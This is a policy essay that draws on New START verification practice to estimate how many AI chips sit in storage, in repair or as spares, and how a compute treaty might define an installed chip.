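Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, including eight at sites that might hold only non-deployed items. Both used all 18 in each of the first nine years, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In the tenth year, each had completed only two when they halted inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. On-site inspections never resumed, though the governments continued to exchange data and notifications.

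Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In *The Uncertain Future of the New START Treaty*, Pifer, Mizin and Jaworek (2023) describe the decision as a departure from the two countries' usual practice of keeping arms control separate from their other disputes. They warn that without monitoring, each side might suspect the other of adding warheads to missiles that carried fewer than they could hold. Satellites can watch for new silos and submarines, but a missile with added warheads looks much the same from outside.

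The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) still listed all three ceilings as obligations on both countries. But the last totals the two sides exchanged were for September 2022, so there is much less evidence that either kept to the limits in the treaty's final three years.

In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries observe the main limits for one more year after the treaty expired. President Trump sounded favourable when speaking to a reporter, but the deadline seems to have passed without an answer from him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's account, last reviewed in April 2026, describes no replacement. The Federation of American Scientists adds that funding cuts at the State Department and at nuclear security and intelligence offices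 have left the United States less able to carry out a new agreement even if both governments wanted one.

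## How many AI chips are bought but not running, and why?

Nobody outside the companies that own AI chips knows how many are in storage. The technology writer Ed Zitron points out in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that the largest cloud companies do not even disclose how much data-centre capacity they have available. The public evidence consists of executives' remarks, leaked emails and estimates that compare chip sales with electricity supply. Some owners clearly hold chips they cannot yet run. Even with enough power, if each chip took three months to go into service, a fleet that doubles every year would have about 19 chips waiting for every 100 installed.

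### Microsoft's chips without a building

In 2024 AI companies were short of both chips and electricity. Early that year, some employees in Amazon's retail business went months without the GPUs they needed, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. By October, some Amazon data centres sometimes lacked the power to run fully because of limits on transmission lines in Oregon, Ohio and Virginia, Fortune (2024) reported.

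In December 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast that his company was short of power, not chips. He did not say that chips were piling up, and Microsoft could have been ordering fewer of them. When he returned to the podcast in autumn 2025, he said his problem at the time was having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He blamed a lack of "warm shells", which Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* explains as empty data-centre buildings that already have power and water.

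Nadella gave no number, so the inventory could have been a few weeks' deliveries or much more. The host had asked him whether the industry might end up with too much computing power, and it was more comfortable for him to attribute idle chips to a shortage of buildings than to weak demand.

*Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) gives a partial figure, for Microsoft. Zitron and the *Guardian* reported in August 2026 that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips, citing a source familiar with its capacity. Zitron calculates that these represent about 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg then reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity centred on AI chips. Microsoft had claimed to add about a gigawatt a quarter for three consecutive quarters, and Zitron accuses it of misleading the public about how much of this was for AI. He believes most of the GPUs bought for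 the industry's expansion are in storage.

These figures do not establish that, because they describe capacity in use, and the gigawatts that Microsoft added may have gone largely to ordinary servers, which AI products also need. Zitron also says he could not tell whether the 2.2 million chips included those set aside for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. If they were left out, the omission could be large. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, some of it rented from Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

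### Amazon's early racks

The most detailed account of stored chips concerns Amazon. In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal emails about a process called Early Rack Receipt. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had usually taken ownership of a server rack after its makers finished it and moved it to a data centre. *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, explains that the new process let AWS take ownership earlier, even if the data centre was not ready.

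"Dark GPUs" is the industry's term for chips that a company has bought but cannot switch on or fully use. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) reports that AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion worth a month after that. Some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but not enough electricity, so finished racks went to intermediate warehouses. The news site Infobae adds that at least one team had no clear plan for getting its incoming racks into data centres.

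An Amazon spokesperson called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where workers will install it, and said the company had systems to track the equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. Amazon also denied that AWS lacked an overall plan. It did not say how much equipment was idle or how long it would keep buying at this rate.

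The sums in the emails are expected receipts, not a measured stock. TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages* describes the first $5 billion worth as paid for, but Báo Mới stresses that the emails do not confirm that all of it had arrived or was in storage. A warehouse that takes in $3 billion worth of racks a month and sends out the same amount does not fill up. Its contents depend on how long each rack stays:

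value in storage = value arriving each month × months each rack waits

At $3 billion a month, a one-month wait would leave $3 billion worth in storage, and a six-month wait $18 billion. The warehouses would have held $11 billion worth by the end of October if deliveries went as planned and no rack left between August and October.

At an assumed $4 million a rack, $11 billion would buy roughly 2,750 racks with 198,000 GPUs, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents. A full rack can need up to 142 kilowatts, so running them all could take about 390 megawatts, not counting cooling.

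On the same assumption, $3 billion a month buys 54,000 GPUs. In August 2026, AWS and Nvidia announced a plan to add two million GPUs across AWS's data centres in 2027 and 2028, an average of about 83,000 a month. The early deliveries are therefore no larger than Amazon's published plans require. That supports its claim to have a use for the racks, but does not show that it has the electricity to run them.

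Early Rack Receipt also shows a difficulty in counting. When Amazon takes ownership of a finished rack that is still in a supplier's warehouse, Amazon's stock of uninstalled chips rises, but the world's stock does not. A treaty that counted chips only after a cloud company owned them would miss those that suppliers still own. New START avoided a similar gap by counting missiles once they left the factory.

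### Why chips wait

Some delay is normal because, even when the building is ready, workers have to put chips into servers and racks, transport them, connect them and test them. In its model of OpenAI's computing power, Epoch AI assumes that chips go live between one and a half and six months after Nvidia records the sale, with a median of about three months. This range is an assumption rather than a survey result, and it may include some delays caused by missing power, since it covers the whole period before a chip runs.

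Missing power or buildings can make the wait much longer. Moody's warns lenders in *Power without delivery* that a finished data centre may not be ready to operate, because transmission lines and grid connections take time. Infobae reports that AWS expects to build housing for construction workers in west Texas, where plumbers and electricians are scarce and projects take two or three years. In October 2026 Reuters reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data-centre developers would face a power shortfall of 32 gigawatts, or about 34 per cent, through 2028.

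*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives two examples of data center delays. The cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts at a New Jersey site by the end of 2025, but only about 25 megawatts had power in mid-December. The equipment took much longer to put in place than the building's shell, which went up quickly. In New Mexico, Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a campus would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029, because the site's power plant needs a gas pipeline that regulators have not approved.

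Knuhtsen and colleagues do not think such delays are typical of large projects under construction. They dispute a claim, spread by news outlets, that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. The claim came from an estimate that developers were building only 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected that year. They say the estimate missed much of the construction under way and included early plans that were never likely to open in 2026. Their own forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent over six months. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells these forecasts and so has an interest in defending them.

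Later reports were more pessimistic. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* cited a count of at least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked that year. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein considered only about 35 per cent of the planned American pipeline credible.

However, the number of troubled projects is a poor guide to the number of stored chips, because a developer that abandons a plan before ordering equipment has no chips to store. The chips at risk of being stored are those bought for a building that is almost finished but has no power. One large site like that may add more stored chips than dozens of cancelled plans.

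Companies also buy early to secure supply. Business Insider, quoted by TechRadar, says Amazon changed its process because it has to compete harder with rivals for Nvidia's GPUs. A company that refused delivery until its building was ready might lose its place in the queue. Zitron's harsher theory is that Nvidia pushes customers to take more chips than they need, though TechRadar advises caution about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July 2026 that even with $220 billion of capital spending the company could not meet all its customers' demand that year. He had an interest in saying so, but AWS's revenue had grown 37 per cent in a year, which would be unlikely if it lacked customers.

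The causes often overlap. Suppose a company accepts a rack in January for a hall that should open in April, but the hall doesn't get power until September. The first three months of waiting come from the company's choice to buy early, and the other five from the lack of power. An inspector who visited the warehouse in March and again in August would see the same crated rack both times and couldn't tell from it that the cause had changed.

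Why chips are idle affects how dangerous they are to a treaty partner. Chips in normal delivery will soon be running anyway, and chips that lack power could start in large numbers once the electricity arrives. The most worrying reserve would be chips bought early by an owner with empty slots that have power.

### How growth enlarges the waiting stock

A growing company must buy more chips than it has running, since the chips it will install over the next few months are already on their way. Suppose that the installed fleet doubles every year and that every chip waits exactly three months between purchase and installation. In three months the fleet grows by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The owner has already bought all the chips needed for that growth, so the waiting chips equal about 19 per cent of those installed. In general:

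waiting chips ÷ installed chips = g^w − 1

Here g is the factor by which the fleet grows each year and w is the wait in years. An owner with one million installed chips would have about 189,000 waiting, or 16 per cent of all the chips it owned. The table gives waiting chips as a percentage of installed chips, assuming steady growth and no retirements.

| Yearly growth of the fleet | 1.5-month wait | 3-month wait | 6-month wait | 12-month wait |
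|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3% | 6% | 12% | 25% |
| 1.5 times | 5% | 11% | 22% | 50% |
| 2 times | 9% | 19% | 41% | 100% |
| 2.6 times | 13% | 27% | 61% | 160% |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for the past year's growth in the world's AI computing power. The number of chips has grown more slowly, because each new generation is more powerful, so doubling each year is a reasonable round figure for chips. At that rate, Epoch AI's range of half a quarter to two quarters gives a waiting stock of 9 to 41 per cent of the installed fleet.

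Epoch AI estimated that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips were installed at Amazon's New Carlisle campus at the end of 2025. You and colleagues had earlier thought that Amazon had acquired a million for the site. If both figures are right, about 300,000 chips were not yet installed. That is 43 per cent of the number installed, close to the table's figure for a six-month wait. But both figures are outside estimates, and some of the million chips may have gone to other sites.

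Real deliveries are also less regular than the formula assumes. An owner opening a hall for 100,000 chips might have nearly all of them in storage a month beforehand and almost none a month later. Two reports made six months apart could miss the peak.

If growth slowed, the waiting stock would shrink even if each chip waited just as long. An owner whose fleet had stopped growing would still buy replacements. If it replaced a fifth of its chips each year and each replacement waited three months, the waiting stock would be 5 per cent of the fleet (0.2 × 0.25). A treaty that capped total holdings would push owners towards this situation. An allowance of 19 per cent for stored chips, set while fleets were doubling, would then be almost four times what normal deliveries required, and the rest could serve as a reserve. (Working spares and chips under repair would come on top of these figures.)

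### Estimates for the whole industry

The best-known estimate of the industry's unused stock is Zitron's. In September 2026 he put the value of AI chips in storage or without power at $200 billion to $300 billion, according to Infobae. He based this on a comparison of the chips companies have bought with the data centres that have opened. In March, in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, Zitron (2026) had similarly compared the power needed by the GPUs sold with an estimated 3 gigawatts of capacity opened in 2025.

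A modest error in either figure can make this kind of subtraction badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies the chips' rated power, 12 gigawatts, by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. If the right multiplier were 2, the total would be 24 gigawatts. That is 6 gigawatts lower, a gap twice the capacity that Zitron thinks opened in all of 2025.

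His figure of 3 gigawatts also looks too low. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, according to its own figures. OpenAI estimated that its rival Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts by the end of the year, and Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips a year earlier implies only about 0.3 gigawatts. Together they would have added about 2.4 gigawatts. That would leave 0.6 gigawatts for Google, Meta, xAI and every other user of AI chips, but Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. If some of the new chips went into buildings that opened before 2025, the capacity opened in 2025 is the wrong figure to subtract.

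Construction has also accelerated. SemiAnalysis expects 51 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity outside China in 2027, with three-quarters of the projects already under construction, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech's Big Plans*. This is about double its figure for 2026, which implies roughly 25 gigawatts that year. Not all of this capacity is for AI chips, and the forecast may not hold.

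Capital spending is no better a measure of stored chips. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the head of SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel calculates that the $600 billion four large technology companies planned to spend that year would rent nearly 50 gigawatts of capacity for a year. He infers that much of the money is for capacity due in later years. A company may spend billions on land, buildings and power equipment before it buys any chips for the site.

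Even so, Zitron's total is not absurd. Moody's estimates that six large American companies could make nearly $785 billion of capital investments in 2026. If, for illustration, half of that went on AI servers, they would buy about $33 billion worth a month. A three-month wait before installation would leave about $100 billion worth uninstalled at any time, even without a power shortage or speculative buying. At that rate, Zitron's range would equal six to nine months of purchases.

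The same calculation counts against his broader claim that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases of chips that take years to install. If chips typically waited two years, all chips bought in the past two years would still be in storage. On the same assumption, 2026 purchases alone would be worth about $390 billion, well above the top of his range. His estimate fits better with an average wait of less than a year, which is two or three times Epoch AI's median. Power shortages could explain a wait that long, but no owner has published the delivery and installation dates that would confirm it.

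## How many AI chips are broken, in repair or held as spares?

No large owner appears to publish the number of AI chips it has in repair or holds as spares. Companies report how often faults interrupt their training runs, but many of those faults do not require removing a chip from its rack. As an illustration, if an owner of 100,000 chips removed 6 per cent of them each year and each repair took 60 days, it would have about 990 in repair on an average day and would want about 70 more as spares. Replacing whole trays instead of single chips could raise the combined total to more than 4,000.

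### What the failure studies counted

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of a run on 16,384 H100s. Unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, about once every three hours, and planned maintenance and updates did so another 47 times. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and 58.7 per cent to GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) repeats Meta's finer breakdown, which attributes 30.1 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, including the fast links between them, and 17.2 per cent to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

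The GPUs in such a run work in step, so a single failure can stop all of them. A software bug or a bad network cable counts as one interruption, just as a dead GPU does, so the number of interruptions is not the number of broken chips.

Meta later reported a lower rate of interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job that used about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate had been about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs to a server. Faulty GPU processors had fallen to 7.4 per cent of interruptions, partly because Meta now isolates misbehaving GPUs aggressively, and memory faults had become the largest single cause at 22.9 per cent. But the researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Again assuming eight GPUs to a server, that is nearly three times the rate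 per server of the 32,000-GPU job, so a rate from one cluster may not hold on another.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published much larger numbers. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs. These include full disks, overloaded CPUs and 9,582 occasions when engineers stopped a job to change its code or data. Only 264 are listed as GPU memory errors or unavailable GPUs, though faulty hardware may also have caused some of the 19,968 errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. One job on 9,600 GPUs had 175 incidents in three months. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* sets the company-wide failures beside that job, which makes the job look far less reliable than it was.

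In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed error logs from the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer, covering its 448 A100s over 895 days and its 608 H100s over 146 days. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100, an older Nvidia model. The researchers suspect the H100's larger memory is the reason. If they are right, future chips with still more memory may need more repairs.

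New hardware can have disruptions much more often. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on a cluster of more than 1,600 newly deployed accelerators, up to seven times the Llama 3 rate per chip.

| Source | Fleet | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Unexpected interruptions of one job | 0.47 per 1,000 GPUs a day |
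| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | Not given | Interruptions of one job | 0.29 per 1,000 GPUs a day, at eight to a server |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 Hopper GPUs | Three months | Incidents on one job, including code changes | 0.20 per 1,000 GPUs a day |
| *SIGMA* | Over 1,600 accelerators | Initial deployment | System disruptions | Up to 3.5 per 1,000 accelerators a day |
| Cui and colleagues | 1,056 A100s and H100s | 895 and 146 days | Time a server was unavailable | 0.6 to 0.7 per cent |

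Few failure rates for rack-scale systems are public. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, the analysts Patel and Nishball (2025) list the unreliability of Nvidia's GB200 and downtime in its backplane among the topics of their comparison with the H100. The backplane is the wiring that joins the trays in a rack, so a fault in it could idle all 72 GPUs even if every one still works.

### Faults that leave the chip in its rack

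A chip that works again after a restart has never left its rack, so its category does not change. During the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation dealt with the other interruptions. Software can restart a job or move it to another server, but it cannot pull out a GPU. (Technicians may still have removed some failed GPUs later, after the job had moved on without them.)

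ByteDance's records show that many failures have nothing to do with broken chips. Across 19 of its largest jobs, retrying fixed 22.7 per cent of failures, and going back to an earlier version of the code fixed another 9.2 per cent. In one month, engineers traced 62 cases of illegal memory access, a typical symptom of a bad GPU, and found that their own code had caused 41 of them.

Another 32.5 per cent of failures ended when the system "evicted" a machine that its checks had flagged, meaning that the job stopped using it. ByteDance also deliberately evicts healthy machines, because dropping a whole group of eight machines is faster than finding the one or two at fault. In one case the system evicted six machines, and several days of testing showed that two had defective GPUs. If each machine held eight GPUs, the 32 GPUs in the four healthy machines were idle for those days, although they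 could have stayed in their racks.

Memory faults often need no new parts either. An H100's memory has spare rows, and when a row fails, the GPU swaps in a spare at the next reset. On Delta, this and related mechanisms dealt with 92 per cent of the H100s' uncorrectable memory errors. The reset can be slow, and one server was out of use for 19 hours while it finished its other work and restarted. Delta's engineers replace a GPU only if it repeatedly fails to swap in a spare row.

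A few bad chips can also produce most of the errors. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong calculations to seven servers. An earlier version of the Delta study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), counted 38,905 memory errors of one type among 848 GPUs, an average of 46 per GPU. But only four GPUs had the fault, and one of them produced 99 per cent of the errors.

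None of these sources gives a yearly rate of physical removal, but they suggest a range. The table shows what the rate would be if a technician had removed one chip for each event in the second column.

| Fleet | Events treated as removals | Implied yearly removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 246 GPU problems in 54 days | 10% |
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | 143 incidents that ended in eviction, in three months | 6% |
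| Meta's later job, about 32,000 GPUs | GPU faults, 37 per cent of all interruptions | 4% |
| Delta, 848 older GPUs | At most 10 GPUs with serious memory faults, in 855 days | 0.5% |

The first three rates are probably too high for single chips, because a restart would have fixed some of the faults. The Delta rate is probably too low, because it covers only memory faults. Cui and colleagues thought the engineers had likely replaced the GPUs with those faults but did not confirm it. Six per cent is therefore a cautious assumption for sizing a spare pool.

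### Hot spares, cold spares and returns to the maker

Owners of large clusters have a strong reason to keep hot spares, which are already powered in their racks and can take over from failed chips within minutes. When a job at Meta releases all its GPUs after a failure and requests a new set from the company's cloud, the search can take up to five minutes. Restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes in all. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes and each restart took ten, the job would spend only 44 per cent of its time training. Keeping a few GPUs on standby removes most of the search time.

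ByteDance's standby machines run self-tests, load the job's software and then sleep in a low-power state until another machine fails. The company estimates how often machines fail and keeps enough standbys to cover simultaneous failures in 99 cases out of 100. That comes to two standbys for a job on 128 machines and four for a job on 1,024, or 1.6 and 0.4 per cent. A smaller operator needs proportionally more. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers with another four in reserve, almost 7 per cent. Hardware problems occurred nearly every week during that run.

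Cui and colleagues simulated a large job on Delta's hardware and found a higher figure. To keep the job available 99.9 per cent of the time, the owner would need 5 per cent more GPUs than the job used. A treaty should not use that 5 per cent as an allowance for stored chips, because the extra GPUs would be in racks, covering for servers that were mostly just restarting.

Better software may reduce the need for hot spares. Salpekar and colleagues divide a training job into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that when one GPU fails, only its group stops. On about 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes a different approach, in which optical switches join independent racks of 64 TPUs and can route around a failure. The operator can therefore put one rack to work in place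 of another without moving a chip or changing anything an inspector walking through the hall could see.

A cold spare may be a single GPU, a tray or a whole server kept on a shelf. It replaces a failed part for the weeks that part is away, while hot spares cover the minutes or hours it takes to restart a job.

An owner may send a part it cannot fix back to the maker, which might repair and return it or send a different one with a new serial number. Some makers of electronic equipment send the replacement before they receive the failed part. An AI chip owner with that arrangement would briefly have one extra chip, and an agreement would need to specify whether the owner or the maker counts the failed chip while it is being shipped back.

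### Sizing the pool

The average number of chips in repair depends on how many chips fail and how long each one is away:

average number in repair = chips in fleet × yearly removal rate × repair time in years

(This is a case of Little's law, a basic result in the theory of queues.) For a fleet of 100,000 chips, a removal rate of 6 per cent and a repair time of 60 days:

100,000 × 0.06 × (60 ÷ 365) ≈ 986

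The owner removes about 6,000 chips a year, or 16 a day, and on an average day 986 of them are in the repair process. To keep every slot full, it needs at least that many spares.

The number of chips away for repair varies by chance. If chips fail independently, its standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, or about 31. To have enough spares 99 per cent of the time, the owner needs about 2.33 standard deviations more than the average, which adds 73 chips, or 7 per cent, for a total of about 1,060. ByteDance uses the same idea to decide how many standby machines to keep, but it counts machines that fail together instead of chips away for repair.

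On an average day, 986 of these 1,060 chips are in repair and 74 are on the shelf. If the owner declared 986 chips in repair and another 1,060 working spares on the shelf, it would hold almost twice as many as it needed. An inspector would therefore have to look at the two categories together.

Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spares, since chance variations tend to cancel out. The table uses the same removal rate and repair time throughout.

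| Chips in fleet | Average in repair | Extra chips needed, 99% of the time | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 122 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 986 | 1,060 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 9,863 | 10,100 | 1.0% |

A spares allowance of 1.1 per cent would be enough for an owner of 100,000 chips but too small for an owner of 1,000. If the larger owner split its chips evenly among 100 sites that did not share parts, each site would need 18 spares, or 1,800 in total.

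All of these figures are small next to the stock of new chips waiting for installation. If the installed fleet doubles every year and new chips wait three months, that stock equals about 19 per cent of the fleet. Errors in the repair estimate would matter much less than errors in the delivery time, unless the repair pool became several times larger.

### What makes an honest pool larger

Several ordinary circumstances could do that. The table starts from the same 100,000 chips and changes one assumption at a time. The last row differs because it shows a stock that the owner would buy at the start and gradually use up.

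| Change | Chips in repair or in reserve | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 986 | 1.0% |
| Removal rate of 0.5 per cent | 82 | 0.1% |
| Removal rate of 10 per cent | 1,644 | 1.6% |
| A bad batch forces 1,000 extra removals within a month | About 1,990 | 2.0% |
| Repairs take 120 days | 1,973 | 2.0% |
| Each fault takes out a tray of four GPUs | 3,945 | 3.9% |
| The model goes out of production, and the owner buys four years of replacements | Up to 24,000 | 24% |

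*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* reports that each tray of a GB300 NVL72, a rack-scale system, holds four GPUs in two "superchips", each combining GPUs with a CPU. If a technician removes a tray because of one bad GPU and sends it away for 60 days, three good GPUs go with it. To keep every slot filled 99 per cent of the time, the owner would need about 1,060 spare trays, or 4,240 GPUs. Removing a whole eight-GPU server for each fault would double the number of spare GPUs needed.

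*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week training run by Reflection AI on about 10,500 GB300s. If these chips were in NVL72 racks and needed repairs at the assumed rate, an average of 414 would be out for repair with their trays, but only 104 of those would be faulty.

An owner can avoid most of this extra stock by doing some repairs on site. Suppose technicians at the 100,000-chip fleet replaced the faulty GPU in each tray with a spare and had the tray back in its rack within five days. The tray's three good GPUs would be away for five days instead of 60. Across the fleet, good GPUs would add about 250 to the 986 faulty chips in repair, instead of almost 3,000. This works only if technicians can replace a single GPU. If they had to replace a whole superchip, at least one good GPU would be sent for repair with each faulty one.

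Chips from a bad batch don't fail independently. A flaw in one production run may show up in hundreds of chips within weeks, which would soon use up the 74 spares that cover random failures. Faults outside the chips can also exhaust hot spares. ByteDance allows for a network switch failure that would cut off 32 machines at once, and it keeps four standbys for its largest job. Early testing helps, as it did on Delta, where most of the serious memory faults in the older GPUs appeared before the system entered regular use.

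Slow returns from repair are harder to judge from outside. An owner normally wants its chips back quickly, since they earn nothing during repair. But under a treaty that limited installed chips and exempted those in repair, it might welcome a long queue as an excuse to hold extra chips. Delays caused by a genuine shortage of parts would look much the same.

Owners need the most spares for chip models that have gone out of production. If the maker no longer repairs or replaces the model, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose 6,000 a year. To keep every slot full for four years, which is about how long leading chips typically train frontier models by Epoch AI's count, the owner would have to buy 24,000 replacements in advance. The owner could instead let the fleet shrink or take parts from retired servers. Still, a treaty partner would find it hard to object to the purchase on technical grounds,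 even though it would resemble a large reserve for breakout. If the agreement capped spares, the owner would probably ask for an exception.

### When a dead chip leaves the count

Some failed chips are beyond repair, and an owner should not have to count them forever. But an owner could also hide working chips by falsely writing them off. If a third of the 6,000 chips removed each year were beyond repair, the owner would write off 2,000 a year. False write-offs at the same rate would hide 8,000 working chips within four years, which is 500 times the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep together outside a monitored facility.

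Under New START, a missile in maintenance stayed subject to the treaty. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that items stopped being subject to the treaty through steps such as conversion or elimination under agreed procedures, with notice to the other country. A sealed launch canister counted as containing a missile until a crew launched the missile or took it out for elimination.

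For chips, the equivalent would be to presume that every one works until its owner has destroyed it and given the other side its serial number. A standard of "disabled beyond repair" that relied on testing the chip would be weaker, because the tests are unreliable. When ByteDance investigated silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error, Nvidia's own diagnostic tool found only 70 per cent of the faults ByteDance was looking for and also flagged some healthy machines. A chip that is unfit for its owner's purposes may also be useful to someone else. A GPU that makes occasional mistakes could ruin a training run across thousands of chips, but it might do well enough at smaller tasks that tolerate errors.

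To get credit for destroying a chip, an owner would have to destroy the processor itself. An owner that crushed only a tray's metal frame and circuit board could try to mount the processors and their memory on a new board. The agreement would also have to define what counts as one chip, as New START did for missiles kept in separate stages, so that nobody could destroy a superchip's CPU and claim credit for its GPUs.

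The presumption would give owners a reason to destroy dead chips promptly, since each one would count against their allowance until destroyed. It would also cause some difficulty for makers, which often want failed chips back intact to find out what went wrong. Makers could keep the chips for that purpose, but the chips would be counted as in repair, under the maker's name, until the maker destroyed them.

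New START also stopped covering a type of missile once a country had converted or eliminated every launcher for it. The same rule would be risky for old chips. A missile is of little use without a launcher, but an engineer could build a new server for retired GPUs. An owner that had shut down its last server of an old model would have no legitimate need for the remaining spares, so it would be safer to keep counting them until the owner destroyed them.

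## What should make a chip count as installed?

New START could use a simple definition of "deployed" because everyone knew what a launcher was, but AI chips have no obvious equivalent. A rack position with power and cooling is somewhat like a silo, but a chip is also like a launcher because it runs the model. The choice of comparison determines what a treaty would count.

### Is the chip the missile or the launcher?

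If a chip corresponds to a missile, a powered slot corresponds to a launcher. A chip in a powered slot is then like a missile in its silo, an empty powered slot is like an empty silo, and a chip in a crate is like a missile in a warehouse. A treaty that followed this pattern would set a lower cap on installed chips, a higher cap on powered slots, and no cap on stored chips.

If the chip is the launcher, the missile is the model or training job loaded onto it. Nobody can usefully count copies of software, so the treaty would count only chips, not software or slots. Chips that can run would fall under the lower ceiling, and all chips, running or stored, under the higher one. The closest match in New START is the nuclear bomber, which had no separate launcher and counted towards both ceilings.

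Suppose a state has 600,000 installed chips, 300,000 stored chips and 100,000 empty powered slots. A stored chip needs a slot and a slot needs a chip, so:

chips it can start quickly = the smaller of (stored chips, empty powered slots)

The state can quickly start 100,000. The table shows how three changes, each made from this starting position, would affect the counts.

| Change | Installed chips | Powered slots (chip as missile) | All chips (chip as launcher) | Chips it can start quickly |
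|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 700,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Buys 200,000 chips | 600,000 | 700,000 | 1,100,000 | 100,000 |
| Builds 200,000 slots | 600,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 300,000 |
| Fills its empty slots | 700,000 | 700,000 | 900,000 | 0 |

Building slots triples the number of chips the state can start quickly but doesn't change the total under a treaty that counts only chips. Buying chips adds 200,000 to that total but doesn't increase the number the state can start quickly. Counting slots is therefore more informative while electricity is scarcer than chips, as it seems to be for Microsoft and Amazon. If chips became scarcer than electricity, owners would have many empty slots and could start every new chip immediately, so the total number of chips would matter more.

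Unlike a silo, a slot can hold very different hardware. A full GB300 rack can need 142 kilowatts to run its 72 GPUs, which are equal to about 180 H100s in computing power. If an older server with eight H100s needs 10 kilowatts, the same power would run 14 of those servers, or 112 H100s. Negotiators would probably do better to measure slots in kilowatts than in chips. They could then separately limit the computing power of the installed chips, in H100-equivalents, much as New START limited the warheads on deployed missiles.

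### Six awkward cases

Either way, the treaty needs a rule for telling an installed chip from a stored one. The rule could depend on whether the chip is in a server, whether it has power, whether a network joins it to other chips, where it is, or what its owner's records show. Six ordinary situations separate these rules:

- A complete 72-GPU rack is in a crate in a warehouse.
- Workers have bolted a rack to the floor of a data hall that has no electricity yet.
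- An operator has switched a cluster off overnight.
- A server has power, but no cables join it to the cluster.
- A hot spare waits in a powered rack for another chip to fail.
- A technician is testing a chip on a bench.

If the aim is to limit what an owner could run at short notice, some answers are fairly clear. The crated rack and the rack without electricity should count as stored. The switched-off cluster, the server without a network and the hot spare could all start within minutes or hours, so they should count as installed. The chip on the bench is running, but it should be counted with chips in repair unless the owner is using the bench for real work.

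In the table, "yes" means the rule would count the chip as installed. One power column shows whether electricity is available to the chip, and the other shows whether the chip is using it.

| Case | In a server | Power available | Power in use | On a cluster network | At a declared data centre | In service for tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crated rack | Yes | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
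| Rack awaiting electricity | Yes | No | No | If cabled | Yes | Disputed |
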